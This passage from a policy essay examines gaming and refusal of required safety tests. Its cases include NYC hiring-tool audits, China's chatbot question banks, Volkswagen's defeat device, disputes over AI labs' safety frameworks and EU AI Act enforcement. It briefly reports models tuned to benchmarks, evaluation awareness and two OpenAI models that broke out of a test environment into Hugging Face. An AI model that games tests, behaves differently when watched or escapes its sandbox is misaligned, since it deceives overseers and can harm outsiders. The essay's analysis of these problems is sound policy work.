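Some of those equal-opportunity offices did reduce discrimination, so a symbolic structure can serve its purpose. When nobody checks what it achieves, it becomes compliance theatre, which meets the letter of a requirement but does little for its purpose. The American frontier AI laws are open to this because a safety framework is much the same kind of structure.

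### New York City's audits of hiring software

Researchers have studied New York City's Local Law 144 more closely than most AI testing laws. Since July 2023, employers that screen candidates with an automated tool have had to get an independent auditor to check it every year for bias by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and prescribes the arithmetic. For a tool that selects candidates, DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the impact ratio of a group as

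impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8, which is the borderline under the "four-fifths rule", an old rule of thumb that American regulators use to decide when a hiring process may be discriminatory.

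Local Law 144 sets no such threshold. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. In DCWP's worked example, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and the rule would require the employer only to publish it.

Tools that score candidates need a different calculation, because a score by itself doesn't select anyone. The auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide large differences in who is selected. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women and places 50 of each above the median, for a ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25. The rule doesn't require the auditor to calculate this second ratio.

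The auditor also does not have to check whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose people at random would get a ratio close to 1.0 for every large group.

The required categories cover race, ethnicity and sex, but not age, disability or pregnancy. The auditor may also omit the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In another of DCWP's worked examples, Native American women are the only one of fourteen combinations of sex and ethnicity with a ratio below 0.8. Their ratio is 0.789, but they are 17 of 2,571 applicants, so the auditor could omit the only ratio likely to attract attention. The exclusion has a sound statistical reason, because a single selection can change a small group's ratio considerably. The tool selected seven of the 17 women, and an eighth would have raised their ratio to about 0.90. The summary must still give the group's size and selection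 rate, so a determined reader could calculate the ratio, but the smallest groups still get the least scrutiny.

The biggest gap is missing data, because the calculation leaves out anyone whose race or sex the employer doesn't know. Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 83% of them, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several, these applicants outnumbered the rest.

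If the earlier example had included 50 applicants of unknown sex in addition to the 100 men and 100 women, the audit would still have reported a ratio of 0.8. But if all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 27%, and their ratio would be 0.53. If all 50 were women whom it advanced, the rate would be 90/150, or 60%, and women would have done better than men.

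When Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This is an extreme case because it assumes that every unknown applicant belongs to whichever group is being examined. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty to leave out when publishing a ratio.

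Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The rule allows made-up "test data" when an employer lacks enough records, and 16% of the audit reports used it. In some cases, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. An employer could post the resulting ratios as its bias audit, even though they reflected only random numbers.

### Why most employers published nothing

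The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. DCWP reads this to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives the score. The employer makes that decision, and the law provides no formal way to challenge it.

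In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to half an hour per employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers, which left them with 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

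About 95% of these employers had no visible audit, but the study can't show how many of them were breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It may also be waiting for an auditor, or have put the report on a page that nobody can find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether the employer should have complied. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to for jobs in the city, which could count as a success for the law or as avoidance.

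Employers also had a financial reason to stay silent. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. An employer that tests honestly and posts a bad result takes a risk it could have avoided by deciding that the law did not cover its tool.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Several auditors told them of clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, could identify only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit.

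If employers publish good results and withhold bad ones, the published ratios should look favorable. They did in the Cornell study, where only nine of the 386 ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. The two findings are mostly compatible, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count. Their sample was also larger and more recent. Neither study shows what the unpublished audits contained.

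DCWP did little to find out. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

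DCWP had taken the 32 companies from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting, a firm that carries out these audits. All 32 had published something, so the review left out companies that had published nothing. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. But non-compliance with this law leaves hardly any evidence unless someone looks for it. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to research why it received so few complaints.

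Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division, with algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities. Stricter enforcement could produce more audits, but they would all use the same arithmetic.

### China's question banks

China prescribes a test for the AI models themselves. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to pass a security assessment first. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, which set out what the assessment involves. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since November 2025, replaced it and kept the main numbers. The standard is officially a recommendation, but companies have to register their services, and the authorities use it to judge applications.

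The company compiles three banks of questions and tests the model on random samples from them:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

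The 31 risks include content that undermines state power or "core socialist values", along with discrimination, breaches of privacy and commercial misconduct. For the first bank, the company has to reach 90% on each of three checks, done by human reviewers, a keyword search and an automated classifier.

Whatever one thinks of the political content, a strength of the design is that a company cannot pass by building a model that refuses everything. The third bank prevents this by including harmless questions about sensitive subjects such as Chinese history and ethnic groups. Many Western refusal tests have no such check.

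Its weakness is that the company writes the questions on which it will then test its own model. The standard recommends updating the banks monthly, but doesn't fix how many questions to replace. Imagine a model that developers have tuned until it answers every question in the old bank acceptably, but which manages only 70% on new ones. If a share f of the bank is new, the expected score is

1.0 × (1 − f) + 0.7 × f = 1 − 0.3f

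Replacing a tenth of the questions would lower the score only to 97%. The score would fall below 90% only if more than a third were new. These figures are invented, but they show how monthly updates can be made on schedule without catching a model that has learned the question bank.

The authorities run their own tests as well as using the company's results. Ryan McMorrow and Tina Hu reported in the Financial Times in July 2024 that officials were putting their own batches of questions to the models. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told them that its model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear. The company consulted its peers, guessed, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt, after months of work. Although this is one anecdote and good evidence on how developers prepare is scarce, it suggests a trade-off. Secret questions are harder to train for,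 but a company that doesn't know why it failed can only adjust the model until officials are satisfied.

Companies can also improve the result without changing the model, by adding a filter that blocks certain questions and answers. This is legitimate, because the assessment covers the service as the public will use it. But passing is then weak evidence about the model alone, which matters when the company also releases the model for download. Zeyi Yang showed in Wired in January 2025 that people could avoid one layer of the Chinese company DeepSeek's censorship by running its model outside its app, although some was built into the model itself.

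### Europe's fuel test and Volkswagen

Cars show what happens when manufacturers spend decades preparing for the same test. Until 2017, new car models in Europe took a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. A driver followed a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers for about twenty minutes while instruments measured the exhaust. The official figures for fuel consumption and carbon dioxide came from this test. (The two go together, because burning a litre of a given fuel always releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide.)

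The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared the official figures with the fuel drivers actually used, drawing on fuel logs, company fuel cards and road tests by magazines. Its *From Laboratory to Road* series found that cars emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 39% more by 2017. The gap grew faster after the EU adopted binding carbon dioxide targets for manufacturers in 2009, as Goodhart's law would predict, and levelled off around the mid-2010s.

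The official figures fell by roughly 30% between 2001 and 2017, which looked like a great success. Allowing for the gap at each end, emissions on the road in 2017 were

(0.70 × 1.39) / 1.08 ≈ 0.90

of their 2001 level. About two thirds of the official improvement had not happened on the road.

Much of this was legal. The procedure let manufacturers test a light version of the car with a fully charged battery and tyres that rolled easily, then declare a figure up to 4% below the one they had measured. They also fitted technology that suited the test, such as systems that switch the engine off when the car stops. These perform better in a test where the car stands still for almost a quarter of the time than on a motorway. Part of the gap had nothing to do with gaming, since drivers use air conditioning and the test was run without it. A manufacturer that declined to use the loopholes would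 have looked worse than its rivals without benefiting anyone, so even a well-meaning company had reason to use them.

Volkswagen, by contrast, installed an illegal defeat device in its diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the cars recognised an emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the full emission controls during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017.

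A manufacturer that pumps up the tyres for a test is using a loophole, which regulators can close by rewriting the procedure. A defeat device changes how the car runs when it detects a test, so a more realistic laboratory cycle would not necessarily have exposed it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the high emissions by driving cars on the road with portable instruments on board.

Both have equivalents in AI development. Training a model on questions that resemble the test is closer to the tyres. Giving evaluators a more cautious model than customers will get, and passing it off as the same one, would be closer to Volkswagen. Evaluation awareness has no real parallel in cars, because a model may learn to behave better under test without any engineer writing software to make it do so. The law on defeat devices punished a company for what it had built on purpose. A developer whose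 model learned similar behaviour in training may have done nothing dishonest, at least until the developer notices and reports the test result anyway.

### Disputes over the labs' own frameworks

When a developer writes its own safety framework, it has less reason to game an outsider's test, but it gets to interpret its own promises. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has legally required large developers to follow their frameworks. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes several cases in which companies allegedly evaded, ignored or weakened their commitments. She writes for The Midas Project, a watchdog that makes these accusations itself, and the companies' replies come mostly through her account.

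In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "High" for cyber abilities. Gallagher argues that under the company's framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in case the model pursued aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to evaluate. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found the wording clear. If OpenAI's reading is right, the safeguards depend on a test that doesn't yet exist in reliable form, and until it does, the company can comply fully with its framework without applying them.

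The dispute with Google that month concerned which model the tests had covered. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". An updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run additional safety evaluations, which confirmed that the launch was safe. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, which would explain the jump in the score. But if Google's second reply is accurate, the company did test what it released, and the complaint is mainly about disclosure.

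The xAI case happened before SB 53's duties took effect. In August 2025 the company published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Goodhart's law would predict a score just under the limit, but we can't tell from a single score whether xAI made the model more honest, tuned it to the benchmark or was lucky.

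Gallagher considers Anthropic's case the most important because she thinks it shows a kind of failure that current laws cannot address. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. The framework is thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and, on her reading, attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped the voluntary policy's central promise, which was to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

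Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. The policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous capability could have forced a very costly slowdown. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But his account shows how a threshold can put pressure on the people who interpret a test, even if nobody changes the test. They must decide whether a borderline result counts, knowing that one answer could force a slowdown.

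SB 53 may have made the thin document more attractive. If the law turns every promise in a framework into an enforceable duty, a careful lawyer will advise promising less. If the company puts its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy instead, the public can still see them and critics can hold the company to them, but the company can withdraw them whenever they become inconvenient. Gallagher points out that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it had complied, because the company had written a framework that was easy to follow.

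### Who relies on the result

A flawed test result does harm when someone bases a decision on it; otherwise it only wastes some time and money. The Cornell students rarely found an audit in half an hour of searching, so few job applicants can have relied on one. Employers choosing software are more likely to do so. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, but the public version of the audit omitted basic figures such as the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even when data on most applicants' race or sex was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which it had failed a tool.

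Europe's fuel figures did much more damage because so many people used them. Buyers used them to estimate running costs, several governments to set car taxes, and the EU to judge whether manufacturers had met their climate targets.

AI test results have a smaller audience, but some of those readers make important decisions. An official at the AI Office may let a company skip an outside evaluation because two benchmark scores are equal. A bank may choose a model because of its published safety score, and a lab's own executives may approve a release after reading a one-page summary that leaves out the evaluators' doubts. The evaluators may know that the test proves little, but if the official, the bank and the executives don't, the company has misled them even though it ran the test exactly as the law required.

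## When may a company refuse a required test or use another one?

A company that considers a test misleading may prefer not to run it at all. It then has four options:

- *Open refusal*: the company does not run the test and tells the regulator so.
- *Delay*: it runs the test later than the rules require, or postpones the launch that would make the test due.
- *Approved substitute*: it runs a different test, with the regulator's consent or under a rule that allows alternatives.
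- *Unapproved substitute*: it runs a different test without consent, and either discloses the change or passes the result off as coming from the required test.

### What European law allows

European product law rarely forces a company to use a particular test. If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. This is called a *presumption of conformity*. A company can sell its product without following the standard, but it must then prove compliance itself.

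Suppose a future standard for AI models prescribed a cyber test that stopped every run too early. A lab could lawfully run a longer test instead, but it would have to convince the Commission that its test was good enough. A lab that ran the prescribed test wouldn't have to prove anything, so labs would have a reason to choose it even though the longer test is better.

No harmonised standard exists yet, so providers can either follow the Code or use their own method. Those that do not follow the Code "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*), which the Commission assesses. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, such a company must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one. It may also get more requests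 for information and model access, because the AI Office knows less about how the company works.

This freedom extends only to the method. A company outside the Code must still carry out the evaluations that Article 55 requires.

Companies that sign the European Commission's Code also have some freedom. In recital (f), signatories recognise that a provider may achieve equal or better safety outcomes through more efficient "alternative means". Such a method should count as an advance in the state of the art and be considered for wider adoption. But a recital only guides interpretation, so it probably doesn't release a signatory from a specific commitment.

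The provider also has to demonstrate the equal outcome, which is difficult for a test. Say it tries both tests on ten models in which it has planted a dangerous ability. The usual test catches six, and the substitute catches the same six plus three more. If the tests were equally good, each of the three disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance that all three favour the substitute would be

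(1/2)^3 = 1/8

The result is encouraging, but a regulator could reasonably ask for more than ten models.

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories normally need independent outside evaluators, but they may go ahead without them if they fail to find anyone adequately qualified. They must have searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators they identified. They must still run their own evaluations and allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

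This fallback covers a shortage of evaluators, and a company cannot invoke it merely because it dislikes their tests. A company could still abuse it, because the company itself searches for evaluators and "adequately qualified" includes having appropriate information security. If the company demands very strict security, it may well find that no evaluator qualifies.

The AI Office was lenient about delay at first. It said in its FAQ that it would not necessarily treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they failed to implement everything at once, and providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But on 24 August 2026 the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers, concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*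 that the office now expects companies to have used the past year to prepare.

A signatory can postpone the full assessment of a new model if it also postpones the launch. Holding the model back until a better test exists is expensive, but nobody can easily accuse the company of doing so for convenience.

### What the American states allow

California, New York and Illinois offer no presumption of conformity and no general right to use alternative means of compliance. Developers there hardly need such a right, because these states don't name any tests and let developers amend their own frameworks. A developer can switch tests without anyone's approval if it amends its framework first, but switching before then breaks the law, even if the new test is much better.

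California has one formal alternative, but it covers only the reporting of serious safety incidents, not evaluations. The state may designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting rules, and a developer can then follow that instead of the state's reporting rules.

### Meta and xAI

In July 2025 Meta announced that it would not sign the Code. The Act's duties apply to companies whether they sign or not, so Meta was not refusing a required test. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, objected that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the scope of the Act. PYMNTS's *Meta Rejects European Commission’s AI Code of Practice, Citing ‘Overreach’* reports his prediction that this overreach would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe and stunt European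 companies that build on it. He cited a letter in which leaders of more than 40 large European companies had asked for a pause in applying the Act.

None of these reasons concerns a faulty test. Kaplan may have been right about the Code's scope, but his complaint would apply even to a test that worked perfectly. Meta also doesn't reject every European code. PPC Land reported in July 2026 that the company had signed a separate one on marking AI-generated content.

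So far, the visible consequences for Meta have been slight. In September 2026 it was still missing from the 21 full signatories listed on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta kept releasing models. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company launched Muse Wonder in October and said it matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. Meta had not said whether it would publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. The Act's open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*), so publishing the weights would not free Meta from the testing duty if Muse Wonder carries such risk.

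The Commission has been able to check Meta's alternative means since 2 August 2026, but it does not seem to have gone much beyond information requests with any company yet. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that was still urging the EU in November to follow up those requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Understaffing may be part of the reason, since *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people.

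xAI accepted the testing rules and rejected the rest. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported on 31 July 2025 that the company would sign that chapter of the Code. According to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs EU AI Act’s Code of Practice on Safety*, xAI thought that other parts of the Act and the Code harmed innovation and that the copyright provisions were too broad. The European Commission therefore expects it to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other adequate means.

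xAI's choice was open and lawful, but companies can make such a choice only chapter by chapter. A lab cannot sign the safety chapter and strike out one requirement it dislikes. Signing also guarantees little about what a company does next. Within a month, xAI released the coding model that scored well above the limit for lying in the company's own framework. A signatory may also withdraw from the Code at any time.

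### What refusal can cost

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine under the AI Act as 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with a turnover of $100 billion could therefore owe up to $3 billion in Europe, while California's maximum per violation would be 0.001% of its turnover.

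In Europe, a company can also be fined for how it refuses a test. Article 101 lists failing to supply information, supplying misleading information and denying the Commission access to a model as separate grounds for a fine. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company solely for refusing an information request. A lab could therefore be fined for declining to explain its substitute test, even if the test is excellent.

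The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. But if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the company has infringed the Act.

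### Is a fine just a price?

A company might compare the fine with the cost of the test and pay whichever is lower. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two American scholars of corporate law, defended this approach in *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers* (1982). They argued that managers have no ethical duty to obey economic regulation just because it exists. In their view, the penalty shows how much the legislature wants companies to sacrifice to follow the rule, so managers may break the rule, and even should, when that is profitable. They excluded laws against violence and similar wrongs.

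The argument has some appeal when a test is useless. If a test takes $5 million worth of engineers' time and protects nobody, running it wastes that time, whereas paying a $1 million fine only moves money from the company to the state.

But the argument works only if the fine roughly matches the harm that a violation can be expected to cause. Suppose that an incident causes $1 billion in damage, the level at which SB 53 counts property damage as catastrophic, and that the state catches every violation:

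$1 million / $1 billion = 1/1,000

The fine would cover the expected damage only if skipping the test raised the chance of such an incident by at most one in a thousand, or one in ten thousand if the state caught only one violation in ten. Nobody knows how much skipping the test would raise that chance, and there is little reason to think that legislators estimated it when they set the maximum fine.

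*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) defines a price as what people pay for doing something the law permits, and a sanction as what they pay for doing something it forbids. Unlike prices, sanctions usually rise with intent and repetition. The fines for violating AI safety laws look like sanctions, because New York triples its maximum for repeat violations and the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of an infringement. Paying a fine also doesn't give a company permission to break the law, since the Commission can still order its model off the market.

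American company law also gives managers little room to treat fines as a cost of doing business. In a 2011 case about the mining company Massey Energy, a Delaware judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Directors who knowingly cause a company to break the law for profit violate their duty to the company. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies.

### The duty to obey a law one thinks mistaken

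The price argument also leaves out fairness. The philosophers H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls argued that people who benefit when others accept limits under shared rules owe it to them to accept the same limits. A lab that skips a required test may launch before its rivals because they took the time to run it.

People disagree about how safe AI has to be and how much testing is worthwhile, and a fairly elected legislature settles such disagreements for the time being. A company that overrules the legislature claims a bigger say than everyone else. The company may be right about the test, but many people who obey laws they disagree with may also be right about those laws.

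A. John Simmons objected in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) that most citizens have no general duty of this kind because they never really chose to take part in the arrangement. This objection is much weaker for companies, because a company's founders asked the state to create it, its shareholders enjoy limited liability, and its managers decided which markets to enter.

The duty to obey the law weakens when the law was made unfairly, and it does not require anyone to cause serious harm. But a test that only wastes time is an ordinary mistake of the kind that fair legislatures often make. If every company could refuse tests over such mistakes, little of the duty would remain.

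In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Heath takes the stricter view that companies should not exploit imperfections in regulation, even where the law lets them. He argues that society lets companies pursue profit because competition tends to make people better off, as long as companies bear the costs they cause and buyers know what they are getting. A company that profits by polluting a river or hiding a defect loses that justification. Regulation corrects many such failures, but always imperfectly, because legislators lack information and enforcement is expensive.

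A flawed safety test is one of these imperfections. Much of the risk from a dangerous model falls on outsiders, and the developer knows more about the model than its customers do. On Heath's view, a lab that knows a test misses dangerous models should neither use a pass to reassure its customers nor drop the test and keep the savings. But his argument gives no reason to value a bad test for its own sake, so a lab that openly pays for a better one is not exploiting the imperfection.

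Competition is a weaker excuse for skipping a legally required test than for abandoning a voluntary standard, because rivals have to run the required test too. A lab that alone holds itself to a higher standard may lose to rivals that don't, which is a serious concern. Anthropic gave much the same reason when it dropped its promise to pause development.

### Can a company refuse on grounds of conscience?

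In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls distinguished civil disobedience, a public breach of the law meant to change it, from conscientious refusal, in which a person disobeys an order for reasons of conscience, as a pacifist might refuse to serve in an army. People who do either usually suffer for it, which is largely why others believe they are sincere. A company cannot go to prison, and its shareholders pay the fine. If refusing a test also lets the company launch a month early, outsiders can hardly tell whether it refused on principle or for convenience.

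Uber's early years illustrate the difficulty. In late 2014 the company began operating in Portland, Oregon, without the city's permission. Many people thought the taxi rules were outdated, and the city legalised such services the next year. But Uber also made its money by ignoring the rules. Although it seemed to be doing so openly, Mike Isaac reported in the New York Times in 2017 that it had used software called Greyball to identify city inspectors and show them a fake version of its app with cars that did not exist.

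A company's financial interest doesn't make its objection wrong, but the company can make the objection more credible by giving up what it would gain. It could keep the model off the market until the dispute is over, or pay independent evaluators to run a more demanding test and let them publish the result whatever it is. If it will do neither, the regulator has good reason to be sceptical. An engineer who risks her job by refusing to run a test she considers dangerous is much closer to what Rawls had in mind.

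### When the test itself is dangerous

A company has the strongest case for refusing a test when running it could cause serious harm. A useless test costs money and may mislead people, but the company can run it, explain publicly why the result means little, and repair most of the damage. It can't undo the harm if a test leads to instructions for a weapon spreading or the model being stolen.

Biological tests can spread dangerous knowledge. To find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, evaluators may have to get it to write working instructions. In a human uplift study, they may also give that help to people who didn't have it before. A rule requiring the developer to publish the questions and answers so that others could repeat the test would spread the knowledge further.

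Evaluators can usually get most of the same information more safely by using a harmless organism that requires similar laboratory skills, working in a secure room, and publishing the score without the answers. California's law already lets a developer redact the documents it publishes to protect public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions where it can and keeps the full version for five years.

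A test can also expose a model's weights to theft. A thief could run the model without its safeguards, and the developer could not switch it off. Under its 2026 regulation, the Commission can request access to weights, source code and the infrastructure that hosts a model, including more access than the company's own employees have. It may also require the company to disable logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the test questions don't leak to the developer. But the company's security team may rely on some of the same logs to notice a theft.

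The regulation requires the access to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission must check the security arrangements of any outside experts before it appoints them. The company can object in writing if it thinks an expert fails the legal criteria. But the article on access makes no exception for a company that considers the access itself unsafe. Such a company would have to persuade the Commission to choose a safer arrangement, such as testing on the company's own computers, or ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision and suspend it in the meantime. The Code similarly requires signatories to consider the security risks of giving evaluators deeper access and to put suitable protections in place, but it does not list those risks as a ground for skipping an evaluation.

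Tests of AI agents can harm outsiders directly. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had acted outside a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). If a regulator ordered a lab to repeat such a test with the same weak isolation, the lab would be right to refuse until the isolation was fixed.

A company that refuses a test because it is too dangerous to run should have to show that the danger comes from the test and would not arise anyway once customers had the model. If a company says it can't test a model because the model would write out a recipe for a weapon, that is a good reason not to release the model. The company should also propose a safer way to test for the same danger and give the regulator the sensitive details in private. Without these conditions, developers of the most dangerous models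 could use this argument to avoid testing them.

Apple's dispute with the FBI in 2016 is a reasonable precedent for how to refuse. A court ordered Apple to write software to help investigators unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple published its objection, arguing that the software could endanger its other customers if it leaked, and asked the court to withdraw the order. The government dropped its request after finding another way into the phone, so the court never ruled on Apple's argument. Apple had a commercial interest in its reputation for privacy, but it made its argument where the government, the court and the public could examine it.

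### Why secret substitution is worse

A lab might run a better test and report the result under the required test's name. Even if its researchers believe this will make the public safer, it is harder to defend than openly refusing the required test.

When a company openly refuses a required test, the regulator knows that a result is missing and can ask why, order another test or block the release. If the company secretly substitutes a test, the regulator receives a normal-looking result and has no reason to question it. The regulator may compare that result with those of rivals that ran the required test, and nobody outside the company will look for flaws in the substitute. The required test also stays in the rules with its flaw, and every other lab keeps running it.

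Secrecy also undermines the company's possible defences. A company that hides its noncompliance cannot claim to accept the fine as the price of its decision, because it is trying to avoid paying, or to be appealing to the conscience of a public that doesn't know what it did. It also risks breaking the rules against misleading information in Europe and California.

Regulators already depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

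An unapproved substitute test is much easier to defend if the company discloses it at once. Suppose that one night a required test starts attacking real computers, and the staff stop it and run a safer version. They have broken the rule, but if they tell the regulator the next morning, the regulator can accept the new result, reject it or order a repeat under better conditions.

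## How can objecting to a bad test be told apart from lobbying for a weaker one?

A company that thinks a required test is bad can run it, report the result and ask the authorities to change it. This is lawful, and the company may well be right. But a company that only wants an easier test will make the same request, often in the same words, because companies don't lobby openly for less safety. Either company could be right or wrong about the flaw, whatever its motive.

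### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want and that it works mainly for their benefit. A rule that costs each citizen a few cents can be worth millions to each company, so only the companies organise. For example, he found that in the 1930s American states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned a lot of them, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

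In Stigler's theory, companies often want more regulation because it keeps rivals out. A $5 million safety test costs a developer with $500 million in annual revenue 1% of that revenue, but costs one with $50 billion only 0.01%. The larger company could sincerely call for a demanding test and still profit from it. Lobbying for a weaker test is the opposite case, in which companies wear down a rule that burdens them. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), call this "corrosive capture."

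Some definitions of regulatory capture are too broad to be useful. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes one from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. Under that definition, a regulator that fixes a misconfigured router because a lab reported it has been captured.

Carpenter and Moss require an accuser to show much more than a result that the industry likes. The accuser has to say what the public interest required, show that the rule moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. For safety tests, saying what the public interest required is often the hardest step, because specialists disagree about what a good test would look like.

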